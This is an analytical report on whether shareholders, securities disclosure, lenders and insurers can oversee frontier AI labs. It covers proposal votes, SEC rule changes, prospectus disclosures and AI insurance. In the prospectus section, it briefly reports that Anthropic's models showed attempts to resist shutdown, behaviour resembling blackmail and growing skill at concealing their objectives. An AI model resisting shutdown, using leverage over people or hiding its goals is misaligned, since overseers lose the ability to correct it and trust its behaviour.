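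The case for founder control is much weaker at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX. Their founders can overrule every other shareholder, as Anthropic's can, but no trust or foundation chooses any of their directors, and none of the three companies has a public benefit duty to weigh against profit. Investors who want safer AI therefore have only the founders' judgement to rely on.

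## What have investors done about AI safety so far?

Founders can outvote everyone else at several AI firms, but outside shareholders can still question management publicly. Since December 2023, they have voted on AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. None of the proposals has won a majority, and almost none was about safety practice, meaning how a company tests its models and decides when to release or withhold them.

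### The proposals and the votes

The first of these votes was at Microsoft, where Arjuna Capital, a small investment firm that campaigns on social and environmental issues, asked for a report on the risk that the company's generative AI would spread false information. Fortune (2024) reported that the proposal won 21% of the vote. In February 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple backed a request from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, for a report on how the company uses AI, according to Sustainable Investor.

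The table lists the main kinds of proposal since then. The last column estimates support among shareholders other than the founders and other insiders.

| Subject | Company | Filer | Request | Votes for | Outside holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | Alphabet, 2026 | United Church of Canada's pension plan | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | Up to 11.5% |
| Training data | Alphabet, 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group | Report on improper use of data | 12.2% | Up to 37.6% |
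| Training data | Meta, 2026 | The same group | The same | 10.2% | About 30% |
| Misinformation | Microsoft, 2023 | Arjuna Capital | Report on the risks | 21% | About the same |
| Misinformation | Alphabet, 2026 | Vancity, a Canadian fund manager | Report on the risks | 9.3% | Up to 28.6% |
| Jobs and workers | Apple, 2024 | AFL-CIO | Report on the use of AI | 37.5% | About the same |
| Energy use | Alphabet, 2026 | Trillium, an ethical fund manager | Explain how AI fits its climate goals | 7.3% | Up to 22.6% |

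The Alphabet estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings that subtracts the votes of the ten-vote Class B shares, assuming they all backed the board. The analysis calls this method conservative, but for shareholder proposals it gives the highest possible estimate of Class A support. Directors and executives own 92% of the Class B shares. If the owners of the other 8% had all supported the training-data proposal, support among ordinary Class A holders would have been about 21% instead of 37.6%.

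Shareholders voted on the energy proposal at three companies, which makes it possible to check how much founders' votes affected the results. The proposal won 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, whose founder has only about a tenth of the votes, 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Without the founders' votes, support at Alphabet and Meta was also around 20%. Support among outside investors was therefore similar at all three companies, and the founders' extra votes account for most of the gap.

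Proposals on military use have come mostly from religious and human rights investors. The Jerusalem Post reported that American Baptist Home Mission Societies asked Amazon's board to look for cases in which the company's sales to Israel's government and the US Department of Homeland Security conflicted with its own AI standards. Microsoft's shareholders faced a related human rights proposal in December 2025. Boardroom Alpha's *Microsoft Corp* lists it among six proposals, several of them about AI.

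Shareholders have also rejected AI proposals at companies outside the largest five. One at IBM received 2.4% support (Boardroom Alpha, *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard*, 2026), and Walmart's shareholders voted down a proposal for a report on how AI affects workers' well-being (Reuters, *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report*, 2026). Shareholders of Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, voted down a proposal on responsible AI that the board called a "solution in search of a problem" (McLauchlan, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*, 2026).

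*A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Hong, 2025) lists the subjects that investors raised, from child safety and copyright to water use and weapons. The list does not include models that could help with a devastating cyberattack or escape their developers' control. The proposal closest to AI safety was to add AI to the charter of Alphabet's audit committee, but it mainly concerned risks to users' human rights.

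One reason is that investors could not file proposals at OpenAI or Anthropic, the labs most closely associated with those dangers. But Google and Meta also train powerful models, and their shareholders could have asked for the results of dangerous-capability tests. Proposals tend to come from churches, unions, ethical funds and political campaigners, who have asked about the harms they already worked on.

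### Why support has fallen

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The drop from 2025 to 2026 mostly reflects a change in what was on the ballot rather than a loss of investor interest. Proposals that returned in 2026 did about as well as before. Support for the training-data proposal went from 12.3% to 12.2% at Alphabet and from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta, while support for the energy proposal at Amazon fell from 20.1% to 18.4%. New proposals pulled the average down, including one for a workers' advisory council at Amazon that received 0.001%.

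The drop between 2024 and 2025 probably reflects a real change of mind among investors, and the advice they receive is part of the explanation. Large investors vote at thousands of meetings a year, so many pay a proxy adviser to recommend how to vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of this business. Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2025) reports that ISS backed 12% of environmental and social proposals in 2025, down from over half in 2024. Skadden's *White House Executive Order Aims To Restrict the Influence of Proxy Advisory* (2025) reports that, for 2026, ISS also replaced its general support for proposals on human rights and climate change with case-by-case judgments.

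Average support for shareholder proposals of all kinds rose to 27.9% in 2026, the highest in recent years, even as the number of proposals fell (Randall, 2026, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*). About half of the proposals filed that year concerned corporate governance, such as voting rights. Investors have always supported these more readily than proposals requesting reports on social issues.

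### What the largest investors say and do

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street treat AI mainly as a business risk that each company's board should oversee, and they rarely support shareholder proposals on how a board should do so. BlackRock backed 47% of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2021 and less than 2% in the year to June 2025. Vanguard backed none of these proposals in the US in the 2024 proxy season.

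The Alphabet results fit this pattern. BlackRock held 2.5% of Alphabet's votes, or about 355 million. The proposal on AI's water use won 185 million votes in total, so BlackRock cannot have voted its whole holding in favour. The proposal on board oversight won 461 million, which could include the full holding of one of the three big managers but probably not two.

The *2025 Proxy Season Review* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) also found that large investors may have been reluctant to share their views with companies that year, when US regulators made it riskier for them to apply pressure. According to Alliance Advisors, all three of these managers have since split their stewardship teams in two and are letting more clients choose their own voting policy. One manager may therefore vote different ways on the same proposal, which makes its position harder for companies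 to interpret.

Norway's government fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, has gone further. In 2023 it published its expectations on AI, asking boards to take responsibility for it, explain how their companies use it and manage its risks. The fund also called for comprehensive regulation. It backed the Apple proposal in 2024, as did the British manager Legal & General. At Microsoft in December 2025, when its stake was worth around $50 billion, the fund supported the human rights proposal and voted against Satya Nadella's re-election as chairman. The proposal failed and Nadella was re-elected. This record fits a universal owner's interest in safer AI, but the fund's expectations cover all companies that use AI and do not specify what tests a frontier lab should run.

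The main organised campaign, the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, has been similarly broad. It mostly asks technology companies to publish ethical principles and show that they follow them. By February 2024 it had support from investors managing more than $8.5 trillion in total, according to Hong, but very little of that money depends on how an AI firm responds. No large fund appears to have sold its shares in an AI firm over the safety of its models.

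### Rules that narrow the channel

SEC staff stopped reviewing most companies' exclusions of shareholder proposals for one season, then ended the reviews permanently on 14 August 2026, as Haynes Boone's *SEC Ends Shareholder Proposal No-Action Reviews* (2026) explains.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that the first season without reviews had not produced the chaos many people feared. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, his evidence was that companies left out proposals at about the usual rate and shareholders filed only six lawsuits. The number of lawsuits is weak evidence, because a shareholder with $25,000 of stock is unlikely to pay for a federal case over an advisory vote.

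In 2025 Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals from its ballot. The SEC staff agreed on five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. At the 2025 rate, two or three would have. Alphabet tried to exclude only one in 2026, and Meta none, so the change has not yet led every large AI firm to clear its ballot of shareholder proposals.

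Shareholder proposals submitted to US companies fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule that makes companies publish shareholders' proposals. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency and has held back state law. Without the rule, state law and each company's bylaws would determine whether the company must publish proposals. No state currently requires this, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. The SEC also wants to stop requiring large shareholders to file notices when they urge others to vote a certain way.

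Under a second change, if a shareholder raises a proposal at the meeting after the company has left it off the ballot, management could vote other shareholders' shares against it unless they had ticked a box to forbid this. Many small shareholders would never notice the box.

The SEC expects companies to save about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie, a campaigner for shareholder rights, objects in *Lobby Day* (2026) that the SEC put no dollar value on the benefits. He cites a study by Vicente Cuñat, Mireia Giné and Maria Guadalupe that found share prices rose by 1.3% when a governance proposal passed. The study is good evidence for keeping the rule, but it provides little evidence about AI reports, since it covers proposals that passed and mostly removed takeover defences.

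The SEC could vote on its final rule on shareholder proposals before the 2027 season. Experts said lawsuits could delay it, and investors feared that states would compete to offer companies the weakest shareholder rights (Webb and Gambetta, 2026, *SEC shareholder proposal changes*). Texas already lets listed companies require a $1 million stake from shareholders who file proposals, and in 2026 ExxonMobil and Dell shareholders approved moving the companies' legal homes there (Alliance Advisors, 2026, *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review*). By contrast, Microsoft, whose next annual meeting is on 8 December 2026, has agreed to preserve proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

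Governments have also pressured proxy advisers and fund managers. President Trump ordered regulators in December 2025 to curb the advisers' influence, and in August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter that had given ISS some assurance about antitrust law. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) stresses that the withdrawal was not a finding that ISS had broken the law. Five states have sued ISS over its advice on sustainability. Glass Lewis will retire its standard voting policy in 2027 and help each client write its own.

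The lawsuit most relevant to AI is about coal. In November 2024 Texas and several other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that they had used their shareholder votes to make mining companies produce less coal. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told the court that the usual protection for passive investors does not cover such voting. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. But a fund manager's lawyers could easily see a resemblance to asking several AI labs to delay their models, and would probably advise against making that request. An investor who asks a single company for its test results runs much less legal risk.

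### When investors pushed the other way

Investors intervened most effectively at a frontier lab when they helped Sam Altman return to OpenAI after its board dismissed him in November 2023. Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion to the company but had no board seat or vote, so it used its money and computing as leverage. Within three days of the dismissal, it had offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave.

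OpenAI's other investors had influence over the staff too. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Employees therefore had a large financial stake in his return, besides any loyalty to him. Some investors also considered suing the board.

The investors' part is hard to separate from the employees'. Staff were angry before Microsoft made its offer, and a company with almost no staff would have been worth little. But the offer made their threat to leave believable, since they could go together and keep working on the same kind of models with the same computing supplier. The dispute was not clearly about safety, so the investors did not knowingly choose profit over caution.

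Investors had less success with Anthropic in early 2026. The Defense Department wanted the company to drop terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department declared it a supply chain risk, which threatened its sales to defence contractors. Some investors reportedly urged the company to calm the dispute. Microsoft, which had agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025, supported it in court. Microsoft also had a commercial interest, because it sold products that used Anthropic's models. Anthropic kept its terms and still raised a record sum from the public in November.

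No OpenAI investor appears to have made a public demand over its training pauses in 2026 or its dismissal of three safety researchers that October. Private investors may have asked questions that nobody reported.

### What changed because investors asked

The clearest successes came from proposals that were withdrawn before a vote. The AFL-CIO withdrew AI proposals at Disney and Comcast after both companies agreed to disclose more about their use of AI, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The companies agreed in return for the withdrawal, so the agreements were a direct result of the proposals. But both are media companies that use AI, and the agreements covered disclosure and workers, not the safety of models.

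Other changes followed investors' requests but may not have resulted from them. Microsoft published its first yearly report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after the misinformation vote. But it had promised such a report in July 2023, alongside the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after shareholders had complained about its work in Israel. But the Guardian had just reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and employees had been protesting for months.

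Alphabet created a board committee for risk and compliance in October 2025. Months earlier, it had agreed to set up such a committee, and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years, to settle a shareholder lawsuit about its antitrust troubles. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal on AI oversight may have moved the company before the vote, but the settlement explains the committee better. The board then cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal.

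So far, investors have probably won some disclosure at companies that use AI and a committee at one company that builds it. There is no known case of shareholders making a frontier developer test a model more thoroughly, delay it or withhold it.

### The climate precedent

Climate change is the best-studied case of investors trying to reduce a danger to the whole economy. Climate Action 100+, a coalition founded in 2017, pressed the companies with the highest emissions to cut them, and it grew to include investors with more than $68 trillion of assets. Its members had advantages that investors worried about AI lack. Emissions are measured in an agreed unit, governments had set targets, and in 2021 the activist fund Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board.

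The best evidence that shareholder pressure works concerns disclosure. Caroline Flammer, Michael Toffel and Kala Viswanathan found in 2021 that companies disclosed more about climate risks after facing environmental shareholder proposals, especially from institutional investors.

The evidence on whether investors get companies to cut emissions is mixed. José Azar and colleagues found in 2021 that companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held more shares later emitted less carbon. The effect was stronger after these asset managers began to speak publicly about climate change, which suggests that pressure played some part. But Vaska Atta-Darkua and colleagues found that investors in climate coalitions cut their portfolios' emissions mostly by holding less of the high-emitting companies, with little sign that those companies emitted less as a result. Davidson Heath and colleagues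 concluded that funds that describe themselves as socially responsible pick companies that already behave better and do not make them behave better still.

ExxonMobil shows that even winning a board election may have a limited effect. A few months after the new directors arrived, the company set a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations. But in October 2023, with those directors on the board, it agreed to buy Pioneer, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion. Directors elected to prepare a company for a risk still owe their duty to its shareholders, and drilling was profitable.

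Climate Action 100+ also lost support from large investors in February 2024, when the asset management arms of JP Morgan and State Street left and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. A month earlier, ExxonMobil had sued Arjuna Capital, the firm behind the misinformation proposal at Microsoft, over a climate proposal. Arjuna withdrew the climate proposal, but ExxonMobil continued the case until Arjuna promised never to file a similar one.

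AI proposals have started from a weaker position than climate proposals did, because the largest asset managers support them less and rules are increasingly keeping them off the ballot. If the climate record is a guide, an investor campaign on frontier AI would be most likely to get companies to publish what they already measure, such as safety test results. Getting them to give up revenue would be much harder. Investors can check a company's climate promises against its emissions, but there is no agreed measure of AI risk, so they would first have to decide what to ask labs to report.

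## Do disclosure rules, lenders and insurers provide oversight?

Shareholders have not agreed on what an AI lab should report, but a listed lab must disclose some information even if they don't ask for it. Lenders and insurers also lose money when a firm gets into trouble, and they can refuse its business or charge more. They could in principle make unsafe practices expensive without a successful shareholder vote.

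### What securities law requires

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public files a prospectus with the SEC. Once listed, it files annual and quarterly reports and must disclose certain events within four business days. The prospectus and the annual report describe the main risks of owning the shares. Companies also may not mislead investors about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

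Public companies must quickly disclose certain events, including bankruptcy, the departure of a chief executive and, since December 2023, a material cyberattack. The list does not include dangerous test results or a model that evades its developers' control.

US courts judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing how likely it is against how much it would matter to the company. In the example of lab X, skipping the tests would cost its shareholders an expected $7.5 billion, or 0.5% of the company's value. Accountants often start from a 5% threshold when judging whether an error in the accounts is material. Courts have no fixed cut-off, but X's lawyers could plausibly decide that X need not disclose the skipped tests. The rest of the market's expected loss of $100 billion would not change their answer, because the legal test is about X's own investors.

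### What the prospectuses reveal

The risk section of Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, and is by far the longest in a chart of technology listings in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). It fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, while SpaceX's fills 38 of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

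Some disclosures are informative. Anthropic disclosed that in testing its models had shown "attempts to resist shutdown" and "behavior resembling blackmail", and that the most capable could meaningfully help people build chemical or biological weapons, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) highlights a warning that the company may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because they have become better at concealing their objectives. The models also do a growing share of Anthropic's safety research, so a badly behaved model could undermine the work meant to catch it.

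In an amended filing on 2 November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that dramatically accelerates research, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Investors had 17 days to consider this before the listing. Few shareholder proposals have led to a disclosure this specific.

Investors learn much less about how a lab decides to release a model. Securities law does not require it to publish how often the model failed a test, who approved the release or what the safety staff advised. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and he thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. By his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals do not, but will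 slow down only if they also slow down.

More detail appears outside securities filings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and external review, and sets rules on what the company may redact. Anthropic wrote the policy itself and can change it.

SpaceX's prospectus covers rockets and satellites at length, and its warnings about harm from AI centre on legal trouble over its chatbot, Grok. The *S-1/A* states that SpaceX's AI products and the social network X "have historically been, and may continue to be" subject to claims about deepfakes and user harms. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported a warning that the company could lose access to some countries because of investigations. SpaceX also named the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws on frontier models as risks,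 according to MLex (2026). The most useful disclosure is that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about sexualised images, as *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports. Accounting rules call for such a reserve when a loss is probable and the company can estimate it.

SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, complained to the SEC that SpaceX had not mentioned that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The SEC declined to comment, and the shares were already trading by then.

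Other large companies disclose less in their annual reports. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies reported at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Microsoft has warned since 2018 that its AI could be flawed or biased and damage its reputation, and Alphabet added a similar warning within months. These passages mostly list risks that any company selling AI could face.

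Unlisted AI labs file nothing. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 filings by other companies that named Anthropic between January and mid-July 2026, and none by Anthropic itself. OpenAI is still unlisted and files nothing.

### Suing over a misleading statement

People who buy shares in a public offering have the easier claim, because under the Securities Act of 1933 they need to show only that the prospectus contained a material error or omission, not that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83. If they fell to $50 because the company had left out a serious test result, the buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in total. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first morning could also sue, but only for losses below $83.

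These buyers must show that their shares came from the offering. That is simple while only offering shares are on the market, but much harder after insiders begin to sell. Anthropic's first lock-up ends on 15 December 2026, so an index fund that buys in January 2027 may be unable to use this law.

Everyone else has to rely on the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5. The investor must prove that:

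1. the company made a false or misleading statement, since the Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone is not enough;
2. the statement was material;
3. the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true;
4. the statement was connected with a purchase or sale of shares;
5. the investor relied on it, which courts presume when the shares trade in an efficient market;
6. the share price fell because the truth came out.

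The third step is the hardest for safety claims. Investors must present facts that strongly suggest guilty knowledge, but a judge normally decides whether the case can go ahead before the investors see any internal documents. They are unlikely to have a lab's test results unless an employee or a journalist reveals them.

The rule covers statements outside SEC filings, including websites, interviews and social media posts. Amodei said at the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. Shareholders could cite that statement if they later found that Anthropic had released a model against its own staff's findings.

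| Company | What it said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia and Global Predictions | That AI guided their investment advice in ways it did not | Paid the SEC $400,000 between them in 2024 |
| Presto Automation | That its AI took restaurant orders without human help | SEC order in 2025, no fine |
| Nate | That AI completed online purchases, which people in fact did by hand | Prosecutors charged the founder with fraud in 2025 |
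| Tesla | That its driver-assistance software was safer than investors later believed | Judge dismissed the investors' suit in 2024 |
| SolarWinds | That it followed strong cybersecurity practices | Judge dismissed most of the SEC's case in 2024; the SEC dropped the rest in 2025 |
| Alphabet | That security failures might happen, without mentioning a flaw it had already found | Settled with investors for $350 million in 2024 |

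The SEC and prosecutors have acted mainly against small companies that claimed to have technology they lacked. Claims about safety are harder to disprove. In the Tesla case, the judge found that some statements were about future plans and that the investors had not shown Elon Musk knew others were false. There is no known judgment against a frontier lab for misleading investors about the safety of its models.

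Alphabet's case matters more for AI labs than the small cases do. Alphabet had warned of a danger as though it were hypothetical when it had already occurred. SpaceX avoids that mistake with the phrase "have historically been, and may continue to be". The ruling gives labs a reason to disclose past incidents, at least in general terms.

Labs also have a legal reason to say less about AI risks. Anthropic warned that its public statements about these risks could be used as evidence against it in court, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). Investors may sue the company for fraud if it plays down a danger, but victims may cite its description of the danger to argue that it knew.

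The penalties are small for companies of this size. The median settlement of a US securities class action was $14 million in 2024, and directors' insurance pays much of a typical settlement. Cases usually take three years or more. SpaceX investors may not be able to bring such cases at all. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, in *Letter to SpaceX re*, objected on behalf of large public pension funds to reported terms that would send shareholders' claims to private arbitration. Few people would pay for an individual case over a loss of a few hundred dollars.

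### What lenders respond to

A lender gets only interest and repayment, however well the borrower does, so it should care more than a shareholder about disasters. But the disasters it cares about are those that would stop the borrower from paying.

The neocloud CoreWeave shows how strong this discipline can be. In July 2025 it sold $2.6 billion of bonds at 9% interest, or $234 million a year. On 5 November 2026, insuring its debt against default cost almost 12.7% a year. If a new bond of the same size had to pay that on top of a safe rate of about 5%, the interest would be about $460 million a year, and the company would have to borrow less.

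The price rose on fears about data-centre construction. S&P rated CoreWeave four steps below investment grade in 2025 because of its debts, its spending and its reliance on a few customers, one of which, Microsoft, had supplied 62% of its revenue the year before. Neither the price nor the rating was a judgement about safety. Decisions about when to release a model are made by customers such as OpenAI, not by CoreWeave, and an accident at OpenAI would affect CoreWeave's lenders only if OpenAI stopped paying its bills.

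Loan agreements contain promises called covenants, and breaking one can let the lender demand early repayment. Covenants typically limit further borrowing and require the borrower to keep enough cash, insure its property and obey the law. In 2024 CoreWeave broke some terms of a $7.6 billion loan, and its lenders waived the breaches. Lenders that expect full repayment have little reason to force a crisis by demanding the money early.

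No public loan or bond to an AI developer appears to include terms on model testing, safety staffing or incidents. The closest term is the borrower's promise to obey the law. Where California or the EU requires a lab to follow a safety plan, a serious violation could also breach its loan agreements, so safety laws add to lenders' powers without any new clause.

Environmental lending offers a model for a direct condition. The Italian energy company Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by 0.25 percentage points if it missed a target for carbon emissions. It missed the 2023 target and had to pay the higher rate. Such a bond works because anyone can check grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, but nobody has an equivalent measure for the danger of an AI model. The penalty would also be small for a lab. An extra 0.25 percentage points on $10 billion of debt would cost $25 million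 a year, while a five-week delay at lab X would cost up to $50 billion.

Rating agencies can respond to safety failures after the harm has become a cost. Hackers stole the data of about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. Moody's lowered its outlook on Equifax's rating in May 2019, citing the expense of the breach. A response 20 months later can encourage other companies to be careful but can't stop a release.

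### Insurers and AI exclusions

Insurers have reacted faster, mostly by withdrawing cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. One Berkley exclusion would rule out claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its own exclusions. Verisk, which writes the standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

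Other insurers sell the missing cover separately. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market. They pay for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which started in 2025, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and offers up to $50 million of cover to those that pass.

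Its founders argue that insurance can make AI safer. An insurer that pays for accidents wants fewer of them, so it will inspect its customers and charge the careful ones less. Fire insurers, for example, promoted building standards and sprinklers. Excluding AI from coverage can also help, since a hospital that can't insure its AI tools has a stronger reason to demand test results from the company that sells them.

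Insurers need data on losses to set premiums that reflect how safe a firm is. Suppose careful firms have a 0.5% chance of a large claim each year and careless ones have a 1% chance. An insurer watching 2,400 of each for a year would expect 12 claims from the careful firms and 24 from the careless ones, a difference just large enough to distinguish from chance. Thousands of businesses use chatbots, so an insurer could collect this evidence in a few years. But there are fewer than a dozen frontier labs, and their models change several times a year, so an insurer would have to set a lab's premium by judgement, using much the same audits and tests that regulators would want.

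Even a well-informed insurer has limited financial reason to press an AI lab for more safety tests. OpenAI had reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million for AI risks by late 2025. If safety tests cut the chance of a disaster by half a percentage point, an insurer liable for the full $300 million would save $1.5 million on average. It could offer the lab a discount of about that size for testing, but the resulting delay might cost the lab billions.

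The size of the possible losses makes it hard for insurers to raise the limit. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. American property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion of capital at the end of 2024, far less than the $20 trillion cost of the accident in the earlier example. Anthropic told investors that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

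Nuclear power shows one way around this. American law requires each reactor site to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute, bringing the total available to about $16 billion. Because they share the cost, operators have a reason to watch one another. Congress had to impose the scheme, though, and the law limits the operators' liability in return.

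Cyber insurance is the closer precedent, and its record is mixed. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found in 2021 that such insurance had done little to improve security. Insurers began to require measures such as a second login step only after frequent, heavy losses from ransomware. A safety system for frontier models should not depend on having many disasters to learn from.

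### Standard safety disclosure

Several proposals would give investors more information than companies choose to disclose. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to file a "Public Risk Statement", in addition to its prospectus, about the harm its products cause to other people. In it, the company would state who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic already has to report periodically on how it serves the people it affects, so it could publish the statement without a new law.

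The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended in December 2025 that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it and report its material effects. Atkins, the SEC's chairman, preferred to rely on the existing general rules.

In October 2026 three senior House Democrats asked Anthropic and four other firms to list cases in which models had escaped control or users had bypassed safeguards, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*. They also asked to be told of new cases within 48 hours, or 24 if critical infrastructure was involved. The requests have no legal force of their own. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, separately asked Anthropic whether its safety controls matched its models' abilities and set a deadline of 3 November. Anthropic's listing went ahead on 19 November.

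Critics object that lawyers soon turn any required disclosure into safe, general wording. The growth of AI risk sections supports them, because a warning that covers everything protects the company without helping the reader. But research on annual reports suggests that even dull text is informative when it changes. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found in 2020 that companies that reworded their reports, particularly the risk sections, later had lower share returns than those that did not. Investors had been slow to notice the changes. Anthropic's new sentence about its safety threshold is this kind of change.

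Numerical disclosures are harder to turn into boilerplate than written ones. Since 2010, US law has required listed mining companies to include their safety violations in their financial reports, although the records were already public elsewhere. A 2017 study by Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these companies' mines with those of unlisted owners and found that safety citations and injuries fell by more than a tenth after the change. Productivity also fell slightly. The study is the best evidence that putting safety information in front of investors can change how a company behaves as well as what it reports.

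Mining already had inspectors who recorded violations in a standard way before the law passed. AI has no such inspectors, and a lab that counted its own incidents could lower the total by looking less carefully. A rule could start with facts that are easier to verify, such as how many days outside evaluators had with a model before its release and whether the company followed their advice. Companies might have to report detailed results of tests for weapons-related abilities privately to a regulator, since publishing them could help attackers.

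### What each can see and enforce

| Channel | Information available | What it can impose | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospectuses and reports | Risks the company considers material, mostly in words | SEC penalties for misleading statements | Every quarter, and sooner for listed events |
| Investors' lawsuits | Internal documents, if a judge lets the case proceed | Damages, largely paid by insurers | Three years or more |
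| Bonds and credit ratings | Accounts, debts and contracts | A higher price for new borrowing | Prices move in minutes, ratings in months |
| Bank and private loans | Private financial reports | Early repayment | Usually every quarter |
| Insurance | Answers to questionnaires, sometimes audits | Higher premiums, exclusions or refusal | Once a year |

California's SB 53 works faster than most of these mechanisms. Large developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also bars them from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the incident reports go to the state, not to investors, and a worrying test result does not necessarily count as an incident.

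Suppose a lab finds in April that a new model gives useful help with biological weapons, and releases it in May anyway. Employees would know in April, while the lab's insurer might ask about testing at the next renewal, its lenders would look at the quarter's cash, and shareholders might read a general warning the following March. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million, which gives staff at a listed lab a reason to report a misleading safety claim. In 2024, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had discouraged them from going to regulators. Direct Message News reports that when an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the company's direction, David Sacks said the listing "must be paused" until someone had investigated. Anthropic went public about two months later.
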